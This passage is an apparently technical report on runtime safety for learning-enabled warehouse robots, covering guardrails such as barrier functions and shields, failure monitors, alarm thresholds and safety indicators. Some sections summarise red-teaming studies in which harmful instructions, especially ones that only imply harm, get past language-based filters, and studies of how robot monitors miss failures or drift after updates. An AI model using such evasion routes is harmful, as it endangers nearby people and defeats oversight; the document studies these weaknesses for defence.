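Force limits can rule out whole tasks. An arm limited to 100 newtons of force can't pick up a box much heavier than 10 kilograms. The limiter could subtract the box's weight and react only to the remaining force, but then any error in the weight it uses would shift the limit by the same amount.

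A separation limit has to allow for how far both the robot and the person move before the robot stops. Suppose the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If it is moving at 1.5 metres per second, it travels 0.675 metres and stops after 0.7 seconds. In that time, someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres, so the robot must react when they are about 1.8 metres apart. In a 2-metre aisle, it would have to stop for almost everyone who walked past. At half the speed, it needs just under 1 metre of separation, so slowing down early lets it keep working closer to people.

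An emergency stop is a last resort because someone has to press it. If they take a second to do so, the robot travels almost 1.9 metres before it stops.

### Switching to a trusted backup

The Simplex design interferes less because it lets an untrusted controller, here the learned policy, run the robot until a trusted backup controller would soon be unable to keep the robot safe. A switching rule then gives control to the backup, which is less capable but simple enough for engineers to verify. The backup might only brake and hold the arm still.

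The rule has to switch early enough for the robot to stop. Leaving reaction time aside, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 0.375 metres to brake. If the rule runs ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.15 metres before the next check, so the rule has to switch with at least 0.525 metres left. The rule for returning control to the policy needs a wider margin, or the robot could brake, creep forward and brake again several times a second.

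Simplex is attractive for a robot whose policy changes every few weeks because engineers have to verify only the backup and the switching rule, not the policy. Zhou and colleagues describe two research systems, SOTER and Neural Simplex, that combine switching rules with backup control. They caution that such methods work only if the robot is in a state it can recover from and the backup is effective.

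### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the policy's action completely. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections that grow as the danger gets closer. Engineers define a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. They then permit only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), which stays positive, so a robot that starts safe remains safe.

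Suppose a robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still. It is d metres away, moves at speed v, can brake at up to b = 3 metres per second squared, and must stop at least 0.5 metres short. A suitable margin is the distance that would be left over after full braking:

h = d − 0.5 − v²/2b

If the robot accelerates at rate a (negative when it brakes), the distance d shrinks at speed v, and the braking distance grows at va/b. So dh/dt = −v − va/b, and the condition becomes

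a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.125 m | 1.25 m/s² |
| 2.375 m | 1.5 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 1.125 m | −0.75 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.125 m | −2.75 m/s² |
| 0.875 m | 0 | −3 m/s² (full braking) |

A larger α lets the robot keep its speed for longer and then brake harder. With α = 4, it could hold 1.5 metres per second until it was 1.25 metres away.

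At each step, software finds the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. If the proposed action is already permitted, the robot carries it out unchanged. Finding the closest action is often a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

The example assumes that the person stands still. If the person starts walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second when it is 0.875 metres away, full braking no longer prevents a collision. They collide after about a third of a second, while the robot is still moving at 0.5 metres per second. Engineers can include the person's speed in h, but the guarantee then holds only if the person walks no faster than the engineers assumed.

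Several groups have added barrier functions to vision-language-action models and tested them on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with obstacles. *VLSA* (2025) introduced AEGIS, a layer that changes only unsafe actions, and by as little as possible. Robots with this layer finished in fewer steps because they got stuck on obstacles less often. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended the protection to the whole arm and whatever it holds. Their filter raised collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot completed more tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the constraints while the model is still generating its actions, and reports 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success.

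A filter can therefore make a robot more useful in cluttered scenes, where a collision often ruins the task as well. But avoiding the obstacle may leave the arm in a position the policy can't easily continue from. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) improved on AEGIS in both safety and task success by also guiding the robot back to its task.

These results are far from what the warehouse needs. In Wilkinson and colleagues' test, the share of runs with a collision fell from 76.9% to 8.8%, so roughly one collision in nine still happened. The fleet's calculation assumes that the guardrail fails on one unsafe demand in 1,000. Collisions with simulated obstacles aren't the same as unsafe demands near people, but the gap is large enough that a filter's mathematical proof shouldn't count as evidence for the assumed failure rate.

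### What each guarantee assumes

Other guardrails predict further ahead or enforce different kinds of rules. Each one's guarantee depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

| Method | How it limits the robot | What its guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Gives control to a backup before recovery becomes impossible | The backup works from every state in which the switch can happen |
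| Control barrier function | Adjusts actions so that the safety margin never runs out | The model of the robot's motion is accurate, and a permitted action always exists |
| Reachability analysis | Keeps the robot out of every state from which the worst disturbances could force an accident | Disturbances stay within the modelled range |
| Predictive filter | Approves an action only if a simulation finds a safe way to continue afterwards | The predictions are accurate, and the computer finishes in time |
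| Logical shield | Blocks actions that would break a rule or make it impossible to keep | The rules cover the hazard, and the sensors report the relevant facts correctly |

Reachability analysis is the most thorough, because it covers every disturbance in a stated range. Suppose dust on the warehouse floor can reduce braking from 3 to 2 metres per second squared. The analysis would assume the worst case and reserve 0.56 metres for stopping instead of 0.375. If spilled oil then cuts braking to 1.5, the robot needs 0.75 metres and the safety guarantee no longer applies. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) states that, under its method for learning a robot's dynamics, the system stays safe only if the model's actual errors remain within a set that engineers defined in advance.

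The calculation also grows very quickly with each added variable. With 100 values for each variable, distance and speed give 10,000 combinations, but six variables give a trillion. Engineers therefore often calculate the set of safe states before deployment, using a model they assume is perfect. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020) warns that these sets become inaccurate in use, and proposes starting with a cautious set and updating it as the robot gathers information about how it moves.

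A predictive filter checks only what could follow the robot's next action, so it doesn't have to calculate every state. It simulates a continuation, which might end with the robot standing still and its arm folded. If the filter can't find a safe continuation for the new action, the robot follows the safe one the filter found a moment earlier.

Logical shields suit rules about order and permission. A shield might let the robot enter an aisle only while the gate is shut, and require it to leave within ten seconds if the gate opens. The shield then has to keep the robot within 15 metres of the aisle's entrance, because at 1.5 metres per second it couldn't get out in time from any further in. If the gate's sensor is stuck on "shut", the shield will let the robot enter and stay in the aisle even when the gate is open and people are walking in.

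### A shield that learns how the robot moves

A guardrail can learn its model of the robot from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a shield and a backup controller with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is. The estimated uncertainty is normally small near past data and larger further away.

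Before each action, the software predicts what would happen if the robot took the policy's action once and then followed the backup for a set number of steps. It represents the likely states at each step as an ellipsoid around the average prediction. For an error tolerance of 1 in 100,000, the ellipsoid extends about 4.3 standard deviations. The robot takes the policy's action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe region and the last one lies within a smaller region where the backup can keep the robot indefinitely. Otherwise, the robot follows the backup.

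The tolerances for each step add up over a run, by the same union bound that applies to repeated tests of updates. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is guaranteed at least a 90% probability of staying safe. Calculating the ellipsoids directly takes much less computation than simulating random futures. Sampling would take about 46,000 simulated futures per action to check the same tolerance with 99% confidence, according to a formula that Goodall quotes.

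Goodall tested the method on ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and steering around obstacles. By the end of training, the shielded system stayed safe in every measured run of every task. Two standard methods that limit violations only on average were often less safe but sometimes earned far more reward. When the cart had to reach a target speed, one scored 152 and was safe 98% of the time, while the shielded system scored 31. In one obstacle task, the other standard method scored 34 and broke the safety limit every time, while the shielded system scored 23 and never broke it. Two older shielding methods were also perfectly safe, but they used exact models of the dynamics and faced no disturbances or sensor noise.

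The most complex task used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. Hopper never broke the safety limit, but the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the policy contributed nothing to the 1,000 points the robot earned for staying upright. Goodall concludes that performance depends critically on the backup and on the size of the region where engineers can verify it. The method also becomes slow with more than about 20 variables. A mobile base with a seven-joint arm already has 20 (ten positions and ten speeds), not counting variables for the box or the people nearby.

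The guarantee does not hold if the uncertainty estimate is wrong, because the shield uses that estimate to set the safety margin. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will stop in 0.40 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres, and a person is 0.50 metres away. The person is five standard deviations beyond the predicted stopping point, so the chance of hitting them is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the true standard deviation is 0.05 metres, the person is only two standard deviations away and the chance is about 1 in 44, but the shield would still allow the action.

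An update can cause this error without any change to the shield. If the model's inputs include position and speed but not load, a robot carrying a heavier box appears to be in a familiar state, so the estimated uncertainty stays small while the real stopping distance grows. The proof also assumes that the possible outcomes roughly follow a bell curve, which Goodall found to be broadly true in most of the test tasks. But a wheel may either roll over a gap in the floor or catch in it, and a single ellipsoid describes those two outcomes badly.

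In Goodall's experiments, the system broke safety limits early in training, before the model was well calibrated. An operator should therefore calibrate such a shield with no people nearby, and repeat this after any update that takes the robot into new states.

Very small tolerances are also much easier to calculate than to verify. A robot that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If the shield alone had to keep violations to one per 10 million hours, each check could have only about a 3 in a trillion chance of error, which corresponds to roughly seven standard deviations on a bell curve. Nobody could collect enough data to show that the model's errors follow a bell curve that far out.

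### Hazards that depend on meaning

Speed and distance don't reveal every danger. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that leaves a blanket on a space heater. Its arm may move slowly and hit nothing, but a fire could start long after the robot has left. A warehouse robot could create a similar danger by stacking boxes in front of a fire door.

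Policies don't reliably avoid such hazards by themselves. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe tasks with hazardous ones that need the same kind of movement, and records how often a policy commits to each task as well as how often it completes it. A low completion rate alone would not show that a robot refused hazardous tasks, because it might have tried and failed. On several tasks, policies committed to the hazardous version about as often as the safe one, or more often. The hazardous and safe rates were 80% and 78% for inserting something into an outlet, and 72% and 65% for a task where the hazard was contaminating a dog's bowl.

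A vision-language model can identify the hazard while a conventional filter enforces the limit. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the model the instruction and a photo of the scene. The model first decides whether to reject the task, as it would for putting a metal cup in a microwave. If it accepts the task, it lists pairs of objects and the positions to avoid. For a cup of coffee and a laptop, the software marks the space above the laptop as a hazard and steers the cup around it.

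Their test scenes include preventable hazards, tasks the robot should reject, and safe variants such as moving a cube instead of a cup. The safe variants matter because a guardrail that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared a plain prompt with a structured set of functions that the model can call:

| Model | Missed hazards, prompt | Missed hazards, functions | Wrongly rejected tasks, prompt | Wrongly rejected tasks, functions |
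|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 23.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The functions helped GPT-4o a great deal, and Sosa Guzmán and colleagues chose it for their robot experiments, partly because of its cost. They say a stronger model can replace it without other changes to the system, but the functions made three of the newer models in the table miss more hazards. An operator who changes the model inside a guardrail should therefore repeat the tests. The method builds its hazard map from a single image taken at the start, so the map becomes wrong if someone moves the laptop while the robot is working.

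Other guardrails predict what an action will do. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that can generate a rough image of the result of a planned movement. A separate network scores the risk from that image, the current view and the planned commands. If the score is too high, the robot backs away and tries again. In simulation, this cut the share of hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without reducing task success. On a real arm, hazards fell by about 86%, from 43 to 6 in 60 staged trials.

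If a robot plans in words, a guardrail can check the whole plan before the robot moves. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues tested a guardrail called RoboGuard on a wheeled robot that gets its plans from a language model. A second language model, which receives no instructions from the user, turns general safety rules into specific ones for the places and objects on the robot's map. Software then checks the robot's plan against those rules and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

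Ravichandran and colleagues tested the guardrail with 70 instructions designed to make the robot cause harm, each in three simulated environments. Under the most effective prepared attack, the guardrail reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed every safe task. On a physical robot, the guardrail blocked all 35 harmful instructions and none of ten safe ones. But ten safe tasks are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, because a guardrail that wrongly blocked a quarter of safe tasks would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

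RoboGuard's check always enforces the specific rules correctly, so its failures come from rules that the second language model missed or got wrong. For instance, the model sometimes failed to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 30 trials of a four-legged robot with a different guardrail. The remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

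Checking only the wording of an instruction works much less well. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) attached harmful purposes to ordinary kitchen tasks in simulation. Three text filters flagged 92% to 98% of instructions that stated the purpose bluntly, but at most 6% of those that only implied it. Human readers recognised 82% of the implied ones. Most filters missed more than half of the implied-harm runs unless Karne and Balaji accepted false alarms on about 10% of harmless instructions.

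Language-based guardrails can also be too slow. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, puts their slow reasoning at about one cycle per second, in which time a warehouse robot can travel 1.5 metres. Geometric filters are fast enough, but they often block valid actions close to a limit. The warehouse could use language-based reasoning to decide which areas and objects need extra care, and geometric filters to enforce the resulting limits.

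### The case for separate guardrails

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that no single mechanism can cover all these dangers. They distinguish action safety (staying within physical limits), decision safety (acting appropriately for the context) and human-centred safety (behaving as people expect and can trust). A collision filter can't detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a language model can't react fast enough to prevent a collision. The researchers propose several specialised guardrails outside the policy, with one layer that assesses risk and another that screens plans and filters motor commands.

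The main alternative to a separate guardrail is to train the policy itself to be safe. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves typical behaviour, but when the policy makes a mistake, nothing stops the motors from carrying it out. Training data also rarely include catastrophic failures. Engineers can verify and update a separate guardrail without retraining the policy, and the policy can't bypass it.

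Karne and Balaji found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of language and vision-language models to separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. The classifier did less well after those models had gone through robot training, especially when the harm was only implied. The information that distinguishes harmful from harmless instructions may still be there in another form, but operators of evolving robots can't assume that it survives retraining.

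Sinha and colleagues also want guardrails, but as a final addition to safety work on data, training and hardware. They say a guardrail for a robot with many tasks may need to be a "safety generalist", whose understanding of hazards covers everything the robot does. They also warn that separate modules can represent the world differently or run at different speeds, causing unsafe behaviour that no module would produce alone. For example, a filter could push the arm away from a worker while the policy keeps pushing it back, leaving it shaking beside the worker's head.

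Kim and colleagues make a good case for separation, but a separate guardrail need not be simple. A speed limiter is both separate and simple, whereas a guardrail that can recognise a blanket, a heater and the danger of combining them is another large learned model, with its own errors and updates. It adds more when its mistakes differ from the policy's. Suppose each misses 1 hazard in 100. Together they miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 200 if the guardrail also misses half of the hazards that the policy misses. WAtcher's risk score relies partly on images from the policy's own video model, so one bad prediction could cause errors in both.

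The warehouse should therefore add a broader guardrail in addition to its fixed physical limits, preferably one that uses a different underlying model from the policy. The operator should retest the guardrail whenever either model changes.

### How guardrails fail as the robot changes

A guardrail's model can go out of date even if its software doesn't change. If worn brakes slow the robot at 2.4 metres per second squared instead of 3, it needs 0.47 metres to stop from full speed instead of 0.375. The operator can check for this by comparing predicted and measured stopping distances at the start of each shift, with the heaviest permitted load. If the robot needs more distance to stop than the model predicts, the guardrail should switch to wider margins at once. Narrowing the margins should require human approval, because a few good stops on a clean floor could otherwise shrink them too far.

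Sometimes no permitted action is safe. A robot might have one worker in front and another behind, so that moving away from either brings it closer to the other. A barrier function may also require braking at 4 metres per second squared when the robot can manage only 3. The filter's optimisation then has no solution, and the guarantee doesn't cover what the software does next. Engineers should search the operating domain for such cases in simulation and choose the least harmful response in advance. They should also record how much braking capacity was left after each intervention. If an update reduces the smallest recorded reserve from 1 metre per second squared to 0.1, the robot is close to running out of safe actions, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A new policy that makes other robots follow more closely can also leave each one less room to stop.

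A backup can become unsafe when the robot's behaviour changes. Suppose the backup folds the arm along a fixed path, which was safe when the old policy worked only in front of the shelves. A new policy reaches deep inside them, so the same path now drives the elbow into a shelf post or a worker's hand. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the policy, monitor and backup together, including the robot's state at handover and any delay in the response. For the warehouse, engineers should trigger the switch to the backup from states that the new policy reaches, first in simulation and then in a test cell. The staged demands used to measure the guardrail's failure rate should also start from those states. Rolling back the policy won't fix a problem caused by a worn joint or a slippery floor.

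Frequent corrections can also hide a policy that is getting worse. In some of Goodall's tasks, the final policy was still unsafe without the shield, although the shielded system had stopped breaking any limits. Hopper's perfect safety record was no evidence about its learned policy. The logs should record the reason for each correction as well as the proposed and executed actions, because a simple count might include thousands of harmless adjustments a day from a barrier function. Engineers can replay the same scenes in simulation with the guardrail turned off, using both the old and new policies, and count how many proposals would have injured someone. They should keep the guardrail's thresholds the same when they compare versions, because loosening a threshold reduces the number of corrections without making the policy any safer.

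People can weaken a guardrail as well. University of York's *New white paper* (2024) introduces a report on AI guardrails and asks whether the idea is over-simplistic. One reason to think so is that a guardrail's protection depends on how people use it. A roadside barrier helps much less if drivers take the bend faster because it is there. In the warehouse, workers who have seen a robot stop a hundred times may start stepping in front of it, and managers may raise its speed because nobody has been hurt. The operator should track how close people come to the robots and how often people force them to stop, and recalculate the separation distance before raising any speed limit.

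## Monitoring the robot and responding to warnings

A guardrail acts only on dangers it can recognise in the moment. Monitors can cover more, including problems that build up over weeks. The warehouse operator needs to watch for four kinds of trouble:

- unfamiliar inputs, such as a customer's new packaging that looks unlike anything in the training data;
- a task going wrong, such as an arm that has dropped its box and carries on as if it still held it;
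- an assumption of the safety case that no longer holds, such as a braking distance measured on a cleaner floor;
- a slow trend across the fleet, such as a rise in unsafe demands that is too small to notice on any one robot.

Each needs its own method because any of them can happen without the others. For example, a robot may handle unfamiliar packaging well, or drop a kind of box it has picked up many times.

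### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and failing tasks

Random network distillation is one way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Engineers train a network on familiar data to copy the outputs of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network copies well on inputs like its training data and poorly on others, so its error measures how unfamiliar an input is. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies this method to the policy's internal encoding of the camera images, because changes in that encoding predict failure better than changes in the raw images. Its system, FIPER, checks for several unfamiliar observations in a row and for high uncertainty about the robot's next actions.

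Unfamiliar inputs often do no harm. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), simulated robots closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes in 41% of attempts. Three methods that measured only how unfamiliar the scene looked raised a false alarm on every successful run.

Agia and colleagues' own monitor, Sentinel, checks whether the robot's plans are consistent. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel samples many plans at each step, measures how much the overlapping parts differ, and adds up the differences over the run. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right soon reaches a high total. This check can miss a robot that is consistently wrong, for example one that puts a box on the wrong shelf, so Sentinel also has a vision-language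 model judge from video whether the task is progressing. On simulated failures that were mostly of this consistent kind, the consistency check alone caught 44%, and the two checks together caught 93%.

Another approach is to train a detector on the policy's internal features, the values its network computes as it runs. *SAFE* (2025) takes these from the last layer before the policy produces an action and uses a small second network to turn them into a failure score. Engineers train this second network on runs labelled only as successes or failures, so they don't have to mark when each failure began. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

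### Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score is useful only with a threshold for raising the alarm. Conformal calibration sets one from successful runs. Suppose engineers will accept false alarms on at most 10% of successful picks:

1. They record 19 successful picks that they did not use to train the monitor, and note the highest score in each.
2. They sort the scores: 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.55, 0.62, 0.74.
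3. They add one to the number of picks and multiply by 90%, which gives 18. (They would round up if the result were not a whole number.)
4. They set the threshold at the 18th score, 0.62, and raise an alarm whenever a pick exceeds it.

If the next successful pick is comparable with these 19, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among them. Only the top two positions are above 0.62, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. SAFE uses a threshold that changes during a run, but the reasoning is similar.

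Limiting false alarms to 5% of successful runs takes at least 19 successful runs for calibration, a 1% limit takes 99, and a 0.1% limit takes 999. Agia and colleagues calibrated Sentinel on only ten runs of a real robot. With ten runs, even a threshold set at the highest score allows a false alarm on about 1 comparable run in 11. The limit also holds only on average over the sets of runs that engineers might have recorded, so a particular threshold can do worse. With 19 runs and a 10% target, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold gives false alarms on more than 20% of successful picks.

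Conformal calibration does not guarantee that the monitor will catch failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet the same 10% limit but catch only about 10% of failures. Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing detection would require calibrating on failed runs too. The warehouse could stage some failures, but the guarantee would then cover only failures like the staged ones.

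The new runs must also be comparable with the old ones. When *SAFE* applied thresholds calibrated on familiar tasks to new tasks, false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

### How good the detectors are

Researchers often rate a failure detector by its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one; guessing would give 50%. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, *SAFE* reached 87% on tasks it was trained on and 64% on tasks it was not. An evolving robot is meant to take on new tasks, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well a detector would work on it.

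Sentinel's results look better but come from fewer runs. When a real robot had to push a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Catching ten out of ten is still consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Its vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, so the model suits a robot that is stuck much better than one that is about to hit someone.

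A monitor's reported accuracy may sometimes reflect only how long a run lasts. In many tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues to the time limit, so a monitor could do well just by raising an alarm late. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the detector with a clock that had no access to the robot's sensors. The clock matched or beat the FIPER detector on four of five tasks in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. On one task, the clock scored 97% and FIPER scored 71%. In another experiment, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's accuracy from 50% to 97%.

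The clock did not beat FIPER on a measure that penalises late alarms, so FIPER does detect something besides elapsed time. *SAFE* reduces the problem by comparing runs over the same length of time. But in another test on two tasks, Li and colleagues found that adding camera images to data on the robot's state and actions raised the AUC by only about a third of a percentage point. They conclude that vision has not yet been shown to give useful early warning. An operator buying a monitor should ask how a clock would have scored on the same runs.

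Newer detectors address particular weaknesses. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated a SAFE-style detector on runs deliberately altered with added clutter and reworded instructions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 on one real-robot policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 on another. However, calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77 on the same data, so the improved detector beat that rule only on the second policy. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUC of 84% on a real robot with 13% false alarms, but the AUC's uncertainty interval runs from 64% to 100%.

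*ReAP* (2026) scores the risk of an action before the robot carries it out, which could give more time to respond. Its training target for a failed run rises steadily from zero at the start to one at the end, so nobody has to label when the failure began. But because the target tracks elapsed time in those runs, the clock test is especially relevant.

All these detectors mainly predict whether the task will fail, not whether someone will get hurt. For now, they are useful for finding robots that need help and as one source of evidence about safety, but they are not accurate enough to replace a guardrail.

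### Why an update can invalidate a monitor

An update can affect a monitor in two ways. The new policy may take the robot into states that the monitor's training data did not include, for example by reaching deeper into shelves. Retraining can also change the policy's internal features, so a pattern that used to accompany failure may no longer indicate it.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) measured how well monitors work when both the task and the robot's policy change, using 434 recorded runs of four policies. Monitors trained on one task had an AUC of 62% on that task. Their AUC fell to 54%, close to guessing, on another task with a newly trained version of the policy.

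Recalibrating the threshold won't help if the monitor now gives failed and successful runs similar scores, because any threshold would flag about the same share of both. So after each update to the warehouse robots, engineers should first run the monitor on staged failures and on successful picks by the new policy. If failures still score clearly higher, setting a new threshold from those successful picks may be enough. Otherwise, the monitor itself needs retraining.

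Jadhav and colleagues propose a monitor that keeps learning. Most of its network stays fixed, but software refits the last layer after every run, using that run's outcome. After the switch, the monitor reached an AUC of 66%, compared with 61% for a monitor retrained from scratch at the right moment. In simulation, it beat a fixed monitor on four of five sets of tasks, with no clear difference on the fifth. This is an improvement, but at an AUC of 66%, the monitor scores a failed run above a successful one only about two times in three.

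The monitor's threshold also adjusts itself, using only successful runs. With a 10% target, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the changes balance when one successful run in ten causes an alarm. After 1,000 successful runs, the overall false alarm rate is certain to be within about two percentage points of the target, even under drift. But the rate could be 5% in one month and 15% in the next and still average 10%. In the simulations, false alarms stayed near the target except when two kinds of drift happened at once. Again, nothing guarantees that the monitor will catch failures.

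An update may also make the arm pass closer to workers on picks that still succeed. If the monitor then raises more alarms, the rule will count them as false and raise the threshold until most of them stop. The operator should therefore cap the threshold and require approval to exceed the cap.

A monitor that doesn't use the policy's internal features avoids part of the problem. Once in service, *RoboMonitor* (2026) needs only the camera images and the task instruction. Retraining the policy can still lead the robot into situations unfamiliar to the monitor, but it can't change what the monitor's inputs mean. The warehouse would benefit from having one such monitor, so that at least one of its monitors keeps working the same way when the policy changes.

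### Watching the assumptions of the safety case

The argument for the fleet's safety depends on assumptions about brakes, sensors and people. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose giving each assumption its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds. A logical rule then combines the estimates. Their example, an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles, relies on six assumptions. One is that the vehicle accurately measures the distance to an obstacle, which matters only when it has detected one.

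The warehouse could use a similar rule to prevent needless warnings by leaving out assumptions that are irrelevant at the time. The robot's braking and the scanner's range matter whenever the robot drives, but the assumption that people walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second matters only when someone is close enough to reach the robot.

The union bound gives a minimum for the chance that all the assumptions hold, even if they are related. With 95% confidence in each of three assumptions, that minimum is 85%. Multiplying the probabilities would be wrong if the assumptions are related, as when one dirty lens affects several of them. Ruchkin and colleagues stress that low confidence means the earlier safety argument may no longer apply, not that an accident is imminent. Their paper sets out a plan but reports no tests of it. The method works only if the confidence figures are accurate.

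Components also need a way to report that they can't work properly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends writing down the conditions each component needs, such as image quality and maximum delay, and having it output "unknown" or a degraded status when they aren't met. For example, a scanner with a dirty lens should give one of these outputs when it detects nobody, rather than report that the aisle is empty.

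### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a level at which people must treat the claim as doubtful. Picks per hour would not qualify, because the number could rise or fall without affecting any safety claim. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting near misses, missed failures and delays in intervention, among other things. With unsafe demands added, these suggest four indicators for the fleet:

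| Indicator | Claim it tests | Level that reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe demands per 1,000 robot-hours | The policy makes no more than 0.1 | Strong evidence that the rate has doubled |
| Near misses per 1,000 robot-hours, counted by fixed cameras | Robots keep their distance from people | Strong evidence that the rate has doubled |
| Unsafe demands that get past the guardrail | The guardrail fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 | A single case |
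| Time from a warning to an effective response | Help arrives while the robot can still wait safely | More than 5% of responses exceed the limit |

A near miss could be defined as a robot moving faster than 0.3 metres per second within half a metre of a person. The cameras that record near misses should be separate from the robots, because a robot's faulty scanner could cause a near miss and also fail to detect it. A single guardrail failure is enough to reopen the claim because such failures should be rare. If a guardrail faces 80 unsafe demands a year and fails on 1 in 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 8%.

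Rates take longer to judge. If an update doubles unsafe demands from one to two per 10,000 robot-hours, the fleet, which works about 15,400 hours a week, will average 3.1 unsafe demands a week instead of 1.5. One week with three unsafe demands is weak evidence of that change, because the old policy would have at least three in about one week out of five.

The operator could count for 130,000 hours, or about eight and a half weeks, and raise a warning if the count reaches 20. The expected count is 13 at the old rate and 26 at the doubled rate. This test gives a false warning 4% of the time and detects the doubling 90% of the time.

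A running test is faster on average. If unsafe demands occur independently, then after N of them in T hours, the evidence for a doubled rate over an unchanged one is

R = 2^N × e^(−T/10,000)

Each unsafe demand doubles R, and R shrinks between them. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance that R ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the operator keeps watching. If the rate has doubled, the logarithm of R grows by an average of 2 ln 2 − 1, or 0.386, per 10,000 hours. The logarithm has to reach ln 20, which is about 3, and it usually overshoots a little because R rises in jumps, so reaching the threshold takes about 84,000 hours on average, or five and a half weeks.

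With ten updates a year, the maker may well replace a policy before the test detects the problem. The operator should therefore restart one test at each update and run a second across all updates, to catch a decline spread over several versions. If a rise begins late, R will already have shrunk and detection will take longer. Preventing R from falling below 1 avoids this extra delay, but the 5% limit on false warnings no longer holds.

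Larger changes show up much sooner. A tenfold rise would take two or three days to detect. Tracking near misses can also speed up detection. If they are ten times as common as unsafe demands and double at the same time, the same test takes about four days.

How much the delay matters depends on how often the guardrail fails. In 84,000 hours, the doubled rate adds about 8.4 unsafe demands. If the guardrail fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, these add 0.008 expected injuries. If it fails on 1 in 100, they add 0.084, which is more than the fleet's tolerance for a year.

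### A graded response

The operator should decide what each warning leads to before it happens, when nobody is under pressure to keep boxes moving. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, describe a simple version for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Above one radiation level it slows down, and above a higher one it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. The warehouse needs more steps:

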